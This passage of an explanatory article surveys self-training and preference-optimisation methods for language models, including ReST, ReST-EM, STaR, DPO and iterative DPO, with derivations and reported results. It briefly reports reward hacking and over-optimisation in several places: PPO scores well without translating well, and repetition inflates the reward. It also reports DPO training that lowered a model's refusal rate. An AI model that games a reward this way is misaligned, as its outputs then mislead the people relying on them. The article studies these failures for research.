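PPO used 24 million samples, more than ReST with one Grow step, but barely improved on supervised fine-tuning, raising the reward by only 0.7 points. Its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues see the drop as a possible sign of reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to score well without translating well. But the reward rose so little that PPO gained very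 little from any such hacking. A badly tuned run would explain both the small reward gain and the drop in BLEU, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a well-tuned PPO could have done.

The SFT loss produced higher rewards than several offline reinforcement learning losses, which use learned estimates of how good a partial translation is. With best-of-N sampling, the best ReST model needed fewer than 10 samples per sentence to match the reward that the supervised model reached with 200.

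### Human raters disagreed with the reward model

To check the rewards, human raters scored translations from ReST and the supervised model from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model, but the raters ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They preferred a single Grow step, even though further Grow steps kept raising the reward. So the increase in reward from 77.8 to 83.1 is not good evidence that the translations improved.

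Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the one it started from. The reward model's training data consisted mostly of good translations, and its scores varied widely on translations that people rated 3 or lower. Repeating a sentence also sometimes raised the score, regardless of the translation's quality. A filter that keeps only the highest-scoring samples will tend to select samples with mistakenly high scores, which is an example of over-optimisation.

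One version of ReST, trained with a loss called B-VMPO, did well with the raters despite a lower reward. B-VMPO includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. As another remedy, Gulcehre and colleagues propose having people rate some of the new samples after each Grow step and retraining the reward model on those ratings, but they didn't test this. It would make the reward model more accurate on the kind of text the policy now writes, but would require human labour in every round.

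### ReST-EM: one filter for right and wrong answers

A verifier avoids much of this problem because it checks the answer instead of predicting what people will think of it. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a program can check. Since the rewards are only 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same responses, so a single Improve step replaces the series. The researchers call the simplified method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, the statistical procedure that GVM-RAFT also uses.

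The derivation starts from the probability that the policy $\pi$ answers a prompt correctly. Write $O = 1$ for a correct answer. This probability is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but for any other distribution $q$ over responses, its logarithm has a lower bound:

$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log P(O=1 \mid x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

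With a verifier, the first term is zero if $q$ gives probability only to correct responses and minus infinity otherwise. The best $q$ is therefore the distribution over correct responses closest to the current policy. The algorithm alternates between two steps.

- The expectation step holds the policy fixed and chooses $q$. The solution is $q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the policy's own distribution with the wrong responses removed. Sampling and filtering produces examples from it.
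- The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and changes the policy to raise the average log-likelihood of those examples. This is supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses.

Suppose a verifier accepts A and B and rejects C and D, and the policy initially gives each a probability of one quarter, so its success rate is one half. After filtering, $q$ gives A and B a probability of one half each, and the bound equals log 0.5, the log of the success rate. If fine-tuning then changes the policy's probabilities for A, B, C and D to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the bound rises to −0.367. This guarantees a success rate of at least 69%, and the actual rate is 70%.

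With unlimited samples and perfect optimisation, neither step can lower the bound, and the expectation step makes it equal to the log of the success rate. The policy therefore can't get worse, on average, on the prompts it trains on. This guarantee doesn't extend to new prompts.

The practical loss also departs slightly from the derivation. In exact expectation-maximisation, each problem gets the same total weight because the probabilities in $q$ sum to one for every problem. Keeping all the correct samples gives easy problems more weight, an imbalance that GVM-RAFT tries to correct by sampling. Singh and colleagues keep at most 10 solutions per problem. With 32 samples per problem, this cap reduces the ratio of weights between a problem solved 90% of the time and one solved 10% of the time from 9:1 to about 3:1.

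### Starting again from the base model

ReST fine-tunes the policy from the previous step, but ReST-EM fine-tunes the original pre-trained model in every round and uses the latest policy only to generate data. Each round's training set therefore replaces the previous one, and errors or other patterns from earlier fine-tuning can persist only if they appear in the new solutions. ReST-EM also leaves out human-written solutions, which may be unavailable or worse for training than the model's own.

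Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the base model with continuing from the last policy, using a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Both approaches did about equally well on APPS, the programming dataset used for training. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems kept out of training, restarting from the base model did substantially better. Continuing from the last policy seems to have made the model more specialised without making it better at APPS.

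### Results on MATH and APPS

The main experiments used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH training set and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the policy generated 32 solutions to each MATH problem or 64 programs for each APPS problem, at a temperature of 0.7.

Repeating the loop helped on MATH. PaLM 2-L, the largest model in the study, solved 41% of the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Singh and colleagues also tried a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which takes about as much generation as three ordinary rounds, and that model solved 40.3%. The improved policy's solutions were evidently better training data than more solutions from the original policy, though three rounds scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than the single larger round.

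On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and performance on the test problems fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both APPS and MATH, so overfitting probably caused the drop. APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH, and every round uses the same ones, so new samples add variety only to the solutions.

PaLM 2-L improved slightly more than a small PaLM 2 model, by 6.34 points versus 5.94 on MATH and 6.4 versus 5.6 on APPS. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty of a single training run. In another test, a model trained on 4,000 MATH problems did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000. Singh and colleagues attribute this to random variation, but repeating the runs was too expensive. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the method still worked on the larger model.

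Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions beat fine-tuning on human-written ones. Part of the reason is that the policy can write many correct solutions to a problem that has only one in the dataset. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues trained on one solution, either human or generated, to each of about 5,000 problems. The generated solutions still gave better results. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text similar to its own. But solutions from PaLM 2-L improved the smaller model more than its own did, perhaps because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the training problems.

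Fine-tuning on mathematics or code did not greatly reduce performance on any task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. The model trained on MATH improved on this benchmark when it wrote out its reasoning.

### The gap between one attempt and many

A policy that solves a problem once in 64 attempts can produce a correct solution for training, but fine-tuning on that solution may not make the policy reliable. Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses is correct, shows how much the policy could gain if it always gave its best answer. ReST-EM raised PaLM 2-L's pass@K at every K that Singh and colleagues tested, usually most at K = 1. The loop therefore hadn't simply traded variety for reliability in this experiment, though that risk grows with many rounds.

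Even so, they acknowledge that accuracy on a single attempt may not reach pass@K when K is large. Sampling 64 responses at inference time and taking the most common answer can recover some of the difference. With this majority vote, PaLM 2-L's accuracy on MATH was 44.02% before ReST-EM and 48.82% after. The base model's majority vote was also more accurate than a single attempt by the trained model.

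The model improved most on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and improved less on those it solved less often. A problem with no correct samples adds nothing to the training set, however many rounds the loop runs.

### STaR: one attempt and a hint

An earlier method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), dealt with unsolved problems by giving the model the answer. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the model made only one attempt at each problem. If the answer was wrong, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and prompted it to write reasoning that led to that answer, a step they call rationalization.

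The training set combined the successful first attempts with the successful hinted ones but left out the hints, so the model learned to produce the reasoning as if it had found the answer by itself. Like ReST-EM, STaR then fine-tuned the original model and used the resulting model to generate the next training set.

Zelikman and colleagues tested it with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the model reached 68.8% accuracy without hints and 72.5% with them. When fine-tuned to answer directly, without reasoning, it reached 60.0%. Hints also raised the share of training questions with a successful attempt from 69.7% to 86.7%.

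On GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, probably because GPT-J could rarely use them. Only 0.5% of the training problems entered the final training set through a hint. A hint gave the model the answer, but the model still had to work out up to eight steps to reach it.

The two groups disagree about whether to use more samples or hints. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 made the results worse, because more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's written working eventually became meaningless. Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7 with good results, and found in preliminary tests that hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

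Differences in the models and tasks may account for this. GPT-J solved only 3.1% of GSM8K problems before training, so many of its correct answers may have been luck. Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers common for any model. With five options, ten random guesses include the right one 89% of the time. PaLM 2-L was much stronger, and a guess rarely solves a competition problem. But a hint makes the right answer easy to reach even with faulty reasoning, which is a danger for strong models too.

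### ReST-MCTS*: searching for better reasoning

Both papers relied on verifiers that check only the final answer. ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) also assesses the reasoning during generation. It replaces independent samples with a tree search like the one in expert iteration, where each branch is a partial solution. A second model, the value model, estimates how promising each branch is, and the search spends more effort on those it rates higher.

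The value of a partial solution runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the correctness of its steps and on how many remain. If $v_{k-1}$ is the value before step $k$ and $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed afterwards, then the new value is

$$v_k = \max\!\left(v_{k-1} + \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}\,(1 - 2r_k),\; 0\right)$$

where $r_k$ is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one. In a three-step solution with no mistakes, the value goes from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is wrong, two steps still remain, and the value drops from 1/3 to 1/9.

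The method labels steps without human annotators. It treats a step as correct if some continuation of it in the search tree reaches the right answer, and counts the steps along the shortest such path. These labels are only estimates, since a continuation can recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by luck. Each round trains the policy on the correct solutions and the value model on the estimated values.

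Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds of the method on three models and compared it with ReST-EM and with Self-Rewarding, in which the policy judges its own responses. They averaged accuracy over MATH and two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and CEval-Hard.

| Average accuracy | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | SciGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.78% | 22.33% | 33.63% |
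| ReST-EM | 26.83% | 24.16% | 33.27% |
| Self-Rewarding | 27.73% | 25.22% | 33.56% |
| ReST-MCTS* | 29.02% | 26.50% | 35.90% |

ReST-MCTS* had the best average on all three models, but the gains were uneven. The training problems were mainly mathematical, yet over the two rounds accuracy on MATH fell from 29.34% to 24.40% for Mistral and from 25.18% to 23.90% for SciGLM. Both models' averages rose because of the other two tests. Adding a few worked examples to the untrained LLaMA model's prompt gave an average of 28.99%, almost the same as two rounds of training.

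This comparison also used a modified version of ReST-EM. All the methods continued from the previous round's model, whereas Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model to limit drift. The results show that search produced better training data under those conditions, but not how it would compare with the original ReST-EM.

The evidence for the value model is clearer when it guides the search on test problems. After further training, this search reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for a majority vote that used the same number of tokens.

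### ReST-RL: restarting from partial solutions

In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) keep ReST's large batch of samples but use it to choose where online training should begin, rather than training the policy to copy the samples. They work mainly on programming, score each program by the share of tests it passes, and train with GRPO. When all the responses in a GRPO group get the same score, each score equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

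The training stage, ReST-GRPO, first generates 30 programs for each problem. It then removes problems whose scores hardly vary (a standard deviation below 0.05). If the best program for a remaining problem scores at least 0.9, the method cuts that program off after various lines and adds the unfinished versions to the training prompts. The policy then completes them in new ways, and GRPO updates it using the scores of the completions.

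An unfinished program makes a hard problem easier, because the policy continues a solution that has already worked. The method cuts programs early more often than late, which leaves more for the policy to write. For a 20-line program, each draw has about an 8% chance of picking the first line alone and about a 3% chance of picking the complete text.

On Qwen3-8B, two rounds of training gave these averages over six programming benchmarks:

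| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.503 |
| ReST-DPO | 0.526 |
| GRPO | 0.590 |
| DAPO | 0.597 |
| ReST-GRPO | 0.655 |
| ReST-RL (ReST-GRPO with search) | 0.689 |

ReST-DPO resembles ReST-EM but trains on pairs of better and worse programs. DAPO is a version of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough groups with varied scores. The last row adds a value model and a tree search over about 100 candidate programs per problem, so only the ReST-GRPO row is directly comparable with the other training methods. The gains over the untrained model were 15.2 points on Qwen3-8B and between 3.6 and 6.7 points on three other models.

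Zhoubian and colleagues also tested the parts of ReST-GRPO separately in shorter runs of 2,000 updates, measuring the average share of tests passed on 500 APPS problems. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.180. Removing uninformative problems alone raised this to 0.193, and adding unfinished programs alone raised it to 0.190. Doing both gave 0.207. Cutting the programs at uniformly random lines lowered the combined score to 0.187, so unfinished programs helped only when enough of them stopped early.

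These runs also show how much less computing time sampling takes when the batch is generated in advance. ReST-GRPO sampled 80.4 million tokens and GRPO 22.4 million, but the two took almost the same time, 405 and 410 GPU-hours. The batch accounted for 56.3 million of ReST-GRPO's tokens but only 96 of its GPU-hours. In a longer comparison on Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 updates each, ReST-GRPO took 1,752 GPU-hours, including the batch, and GRPO took 2,080.

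## What does DPO learn from a pair of responses?

Unlike RAFT and ReST, DPO trains on both a chosen and a rejected response, and needs only a label marking which is better. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the penalised RLHF objective by showing that the policy's own probabilities can replace a separate reward model.

### From the objective to the loss

For any reward function, the penalised objective has an exact solution:

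$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check that no other policy does better, rewrite the objective for a single prompt using $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

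The policy $\pi$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

In the example about the sky, A, B, C and D score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and each starts with a probability of one quarter. With beta at 0.1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% and 0.06%. Its objective value is 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a policy that always gives A. With beta at 0.5, the probabilities stay closer together, at 38.3%, 31.3%, 21.0% and 9.4%.

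For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum covers every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for both responses, cancels. For A and D with $\beta = 0.1$, the log ratios multiplied by $\beta$ are 0.104 and −0.596. These differ by 0.7, as the original scores do, and so give the same 67% chance that a labeller prefers A.

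DPO puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the negative log of the predicted probability of the labeller's choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with beta times the log ratio as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that $Z(x)$ can be left out without loss of generality, because adding a term that depends only on the prompt to a reward function changes neither the choices it predicts nor its optimal policy.

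### The loss and gradient for one pair

Suppose a labeller prefers A to D and beta is 0.1. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training moves the probability of A from 25% to 35% and that of D from 25% to 10%, the log ratios become 0.336 and −0.916. Their difference, multiplied by beta, is 0.125, and the loss falls to 0.632.

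The gradient shows how each pair changes the policy. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In a response of several hundred tokens, small changes to each token add up, so the log ratios of the two responses can differ by 20 or more. With beta at 0.1, a difference of 20 lowers the weight to 0.12 if it favors the chosen response and raises it to 0.88 if it favors the rejected one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language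 model could degenerate.

Over a long training run, a minority of difficult pairs receives much of the weight. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up the weights that 1,000 pairs received while they trained two small GPT-2 models. The top tenth of pairs by weight received about 11% of the total early in training and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data, far more passes than developers normally make.

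The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on whether it now favours the chosen response. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than that of the chosen one, and training closes 40 of that gap. With beta at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.018 and the pair has almost no further effect, yet the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

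### One pass over a fixed dataset

In the published method, developers first sample pairs of responses from the reference model and have them labelled, as they would for a reward model. They then minimise the DPO loss on that fixed dataset. The policy generates nothing during training, even if developers go through the dataset several times, so DPO by itself is offline and not a loop.

Developers often skip the sampling too and reuse a public dataset such as *UltraFeedback*, which contains responses from many other models. *DCRM* (2025) notes that the chosen and rejected responses in such datasets often come from different models, and that the label sometimes reflects only which model is stronger overall. If the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference model, so that the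 reference model is closer to the data.

The mismatch matters because the comparisons may concern text that the policy hardly ever writes. The optimal policy only rescales the reference model's probabilities. With beta at 0.1, an advantage of 0.7 in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 1,100. That isn't enough to make a response common if the reference model's own answers are a billion times more probable. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, however improbable its responses, so *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) makes too strong a claim when it argues that the gradient vanishes for responses this rare.

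A fixed dataset may also lack the best responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that a training step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the dataset contains no comparison involving it. Their proof assumes that each response's log ratio can be adjusted separately. In a real network, all responses share parameters, so training can change the probability of responses that no labeller has seen, for better or worse.

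In experiments, a model's own responses are not always the better training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on either *UltraFeedback* pairs or pairs sampled from the model itself, and labelled both with the same preference model. They measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a strong baseline.

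| Win rate | Before DPO | *UltraFeedback* pairs | Model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from *UltraFeedback* pairs, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. Once Zephyr had trained on *UltraFeedback*, however, its own responses added 12.5 points, while a second pass on *UltraFeedback* pairs added only 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits more from high-quality ones. A weak model may produce too few good responses to choose from.

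### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log ratios, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. If A falls from 25% to 20% and D from 25% to 2%, the loss is 0.585, lower than the 0.632 in the earlier case, where A rose to 35%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that lowering the rejected response's probability towards zero can keep reducing the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one.

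*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that when Pythia-410M, a small language model, was trained on HH-RLHF, both responses in a pair could lose probability even as the gap between them widened. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probability of chosen responses also falls on test data.

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be correct, depending on which responses gain the lost probability. If the pair had been C and D, C would be the chosen response, but the optimal policy with beta at 0.1 still lowers its probability from 25% to 3.5%, because A and B are better.

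Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this with single-word answers in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The model represents each word as a vector, and the update follows the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two words have in common cancels out, and what remains can raise the probability of a word with the opposite meaning.

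For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts each token. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_c, s_r \rangle - \lVert s_c \rVert^2$$

One experiment trained models on groups of 512 *UltraFeedback* pairs, with scores that differed from group to group. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the losses.

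Training on pairs in which both responses are acceptable can have serious consequences. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses the model had generated. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. Sampling the responses from the reference model therefore doesn't prevent this failure.

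*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a more general argument about the loss, that it must make the chosen response less likely. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the log ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. But this average includes both chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen ones can still become more likely, as they did in the low-scoring groups above.

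Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* that the DPO loss follows both from the intended objective and from one that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset, so the loss gives no way to tell the two apart. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for the second objective cuts both responses in the pair to at most 37% of their starting probability.

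They also measured the fall over repeated passes through the same data. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. The model's win rate against its starting version was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The run used a low beta of 0.01 and gained little even at its best, so it is better evidence that repeating a fixed dataset can do harm than of how quickly a well-tuned run would deteriorate.

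### Adding a likelihood term

A common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the policy that raised A to 35% has a total loss of 0.737, and the policy that lowered A to 20% has a loss of 0.746, so the new term reverses their order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar term in SLiC-HF, another method from 2023 that trains on pairs.

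In the refusal experiment, the likelihood term prevented the drop in the refusal rate. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the rate further. However, the likelihood term adds a coefficient to tune, and it trains the policy to copy the chosen response, which is useful only if that response is good.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall in the probability of chosen responses under DPO to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. Adding a regularising term aimed at such tokens kept the probability of the chosen responses almost steady.

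### Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of each response in the pair separately. They started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model, and used 4,603 prompts from *Open Assistant 2* and 41,633 from *UltraFeedback*. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

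| Chosen | Rejected | *Open Assistant 2* | *UltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On *UltraFeedback*, changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. But a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate these effects. When the gap was nearly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap seemed to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses in those datasets were also somewhat better. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

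Other benchmarks were less sensitive. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems varied by only 2.2 points across the seven *UltraFeedback* versions.

Pan and colleagues also kept the best chosen responses fixed and generated the rejected ones from the current policy during training. They prove that, for small beta, this is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. On UltraFeedback, it reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 36.5% for ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. Ordinary DPO had a larger lead over supervised fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions (62.2% against 57.1%). The rejected responses may therefore matter more for some abilities than for others.

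Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, challenge the view that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. In a simple test, they started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, so the model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond the number of headings in either response.

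They then used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. The chosen responses came from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a version half that size. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's original preference data, which had responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen responses helped, but only until they were about as good as those of the model being trained. The gains from widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses levelled off too. Some of the low-tier responses in Pan and colleagues' experiments may have been worse than the trained model's own. Even very good responses could do harm. Training on a 72-billion-parameter model's responses paired with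 those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse. It became less likely to produce either response in a pair, and Geng and colleagues suggest that it was learning to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

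## How is DPO run for several rounds?

After DPO training, a policy may no longer write the responses compared in the old preference pairs. Iterative DPO replaces those pairs with new ones made from the trained policy's responses, then trains again. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the name to a 2023 paper that used a fixed reward model to score the responses. One round has four steps.

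1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Score every response.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one or, if a verifier supplies the scores, pair correct responses with incorrect ones. Skip prompts whose responses all score the same.
4. Train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss, then return to step 1 with the new policy.

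In the example about the sky, the first round pairs A with D. If training reached the best policy for a beta of 0.1, the policy would then give A about 70% of the time and B most of the rest. The next batch would mostly compare A with B, a comparison missing from the first round. About a quarter of batches of four would contain only A and yield no pair, so there are fewer pairs to train on as the policy improves.

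Developers can keep or discard the pairs from earlier rounds, and can reuse the same prompts or use new ones. The two main design choices are which reference model to use in the DPO loss and where the scores come from.

### A fixed or a moving reference model

Suppose that the reward $r$ never changes, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs cover every response, and the policy reaches the minimum of the loss. If the reference model is always the starting model $\pi_0$, every round then has the same optimum as a single pass of DPO, which is the starting probabilities multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. New pairs still help a real policy get closer to this optimum, because they supply comparisons that the earlier data lacked. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the optimum may depend on which responses are sampled if preferences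 don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, the optimum moves. Every round multiplies the current probabilities by the same factor, and after $T$ rounds the factors have accumulated:

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

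This is the policy that a single round would produce with beta divided by $T$.

In this example, a prompt has two possible responses. The better one has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.10, and the worse one has a reward of 0. With beta at 0.5, each round with a moving reference multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^2$, about 7.4. The last column gives the policy's value under the original penalised objective, with the starting model as the reference.

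| Round | Better response, fixed reference | Better response, moving reference | Original objective, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.98 | −0.10 |

Two rounds score lower on the original objective than no training. With a moving reference, each round penalises only the distance from the previous policy, so the reward influences the final policy more than the developer intended when choosing beta. This is an advantage if the reward is accurate and the original beta was too high. A developer who wants to keep the original target can raise beta. Three rounds with a moving reference and a beta of 1.5 lead to the same policy as one round with a beta of 0.5, but they use fresh pairs in each round.

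Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a matching result for a simple model in which the responses are numbers, the policy is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the reward falls with squared distance from the right answer. After $t$ rounds with a moving reference, the policy's average error is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

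times what it was at the start. With beta equal to $2\sigma_0^2$, the error falls to a half, a third and then a quarter. The variance shrinks by the same factor, so the policy approaches the right answer and loses its variety at the same rate.

The choice of reference affects how strongly each pair changes the policy. With a fixed reference, the log ratios between the policy and the reference grow from round to round, and pairs that the policy already separates well get little weight in the gradient. Resetting the reference to the current policy each round returns the log ratios to zero, so every pair starts again with a weight of 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the growing penalty for moving away from a fixed reference the "stale reference model problem". It describes a compromise, TR-DPO (Trust Region DPO), which periodically replaces the reference with a weighted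 average of the current policy and the old reference, where the policy has weight $\alpha$.

If the averaging applied to log-probabilities, the exact calculation would give a total factor of $e^{(1+\alpha(T-1))r/\beta}$ after $T$ rounds with one reference update between consecutive rounds. An $\alpha$ of 0 corresponds to the fixed reference and an $\alpha$ of 1 to the fully moving one. In the example, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would bring the better response to 0.86 after three rounds, compared with two for the fully moving reference.

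Current work commonly updates the reference model between rounds. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features inside other language models, runs two rounds of DPO. The model from the first round generates the preference pairs for the second round and serves as the reference in that round. The risk is that mistakes from one round carry over into the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that when a policy trained on noisy labels becomes the reference, it carries their bias into the next objective. Over-optimisation, on this argument, depends on the stability of the reference as well as on beta.

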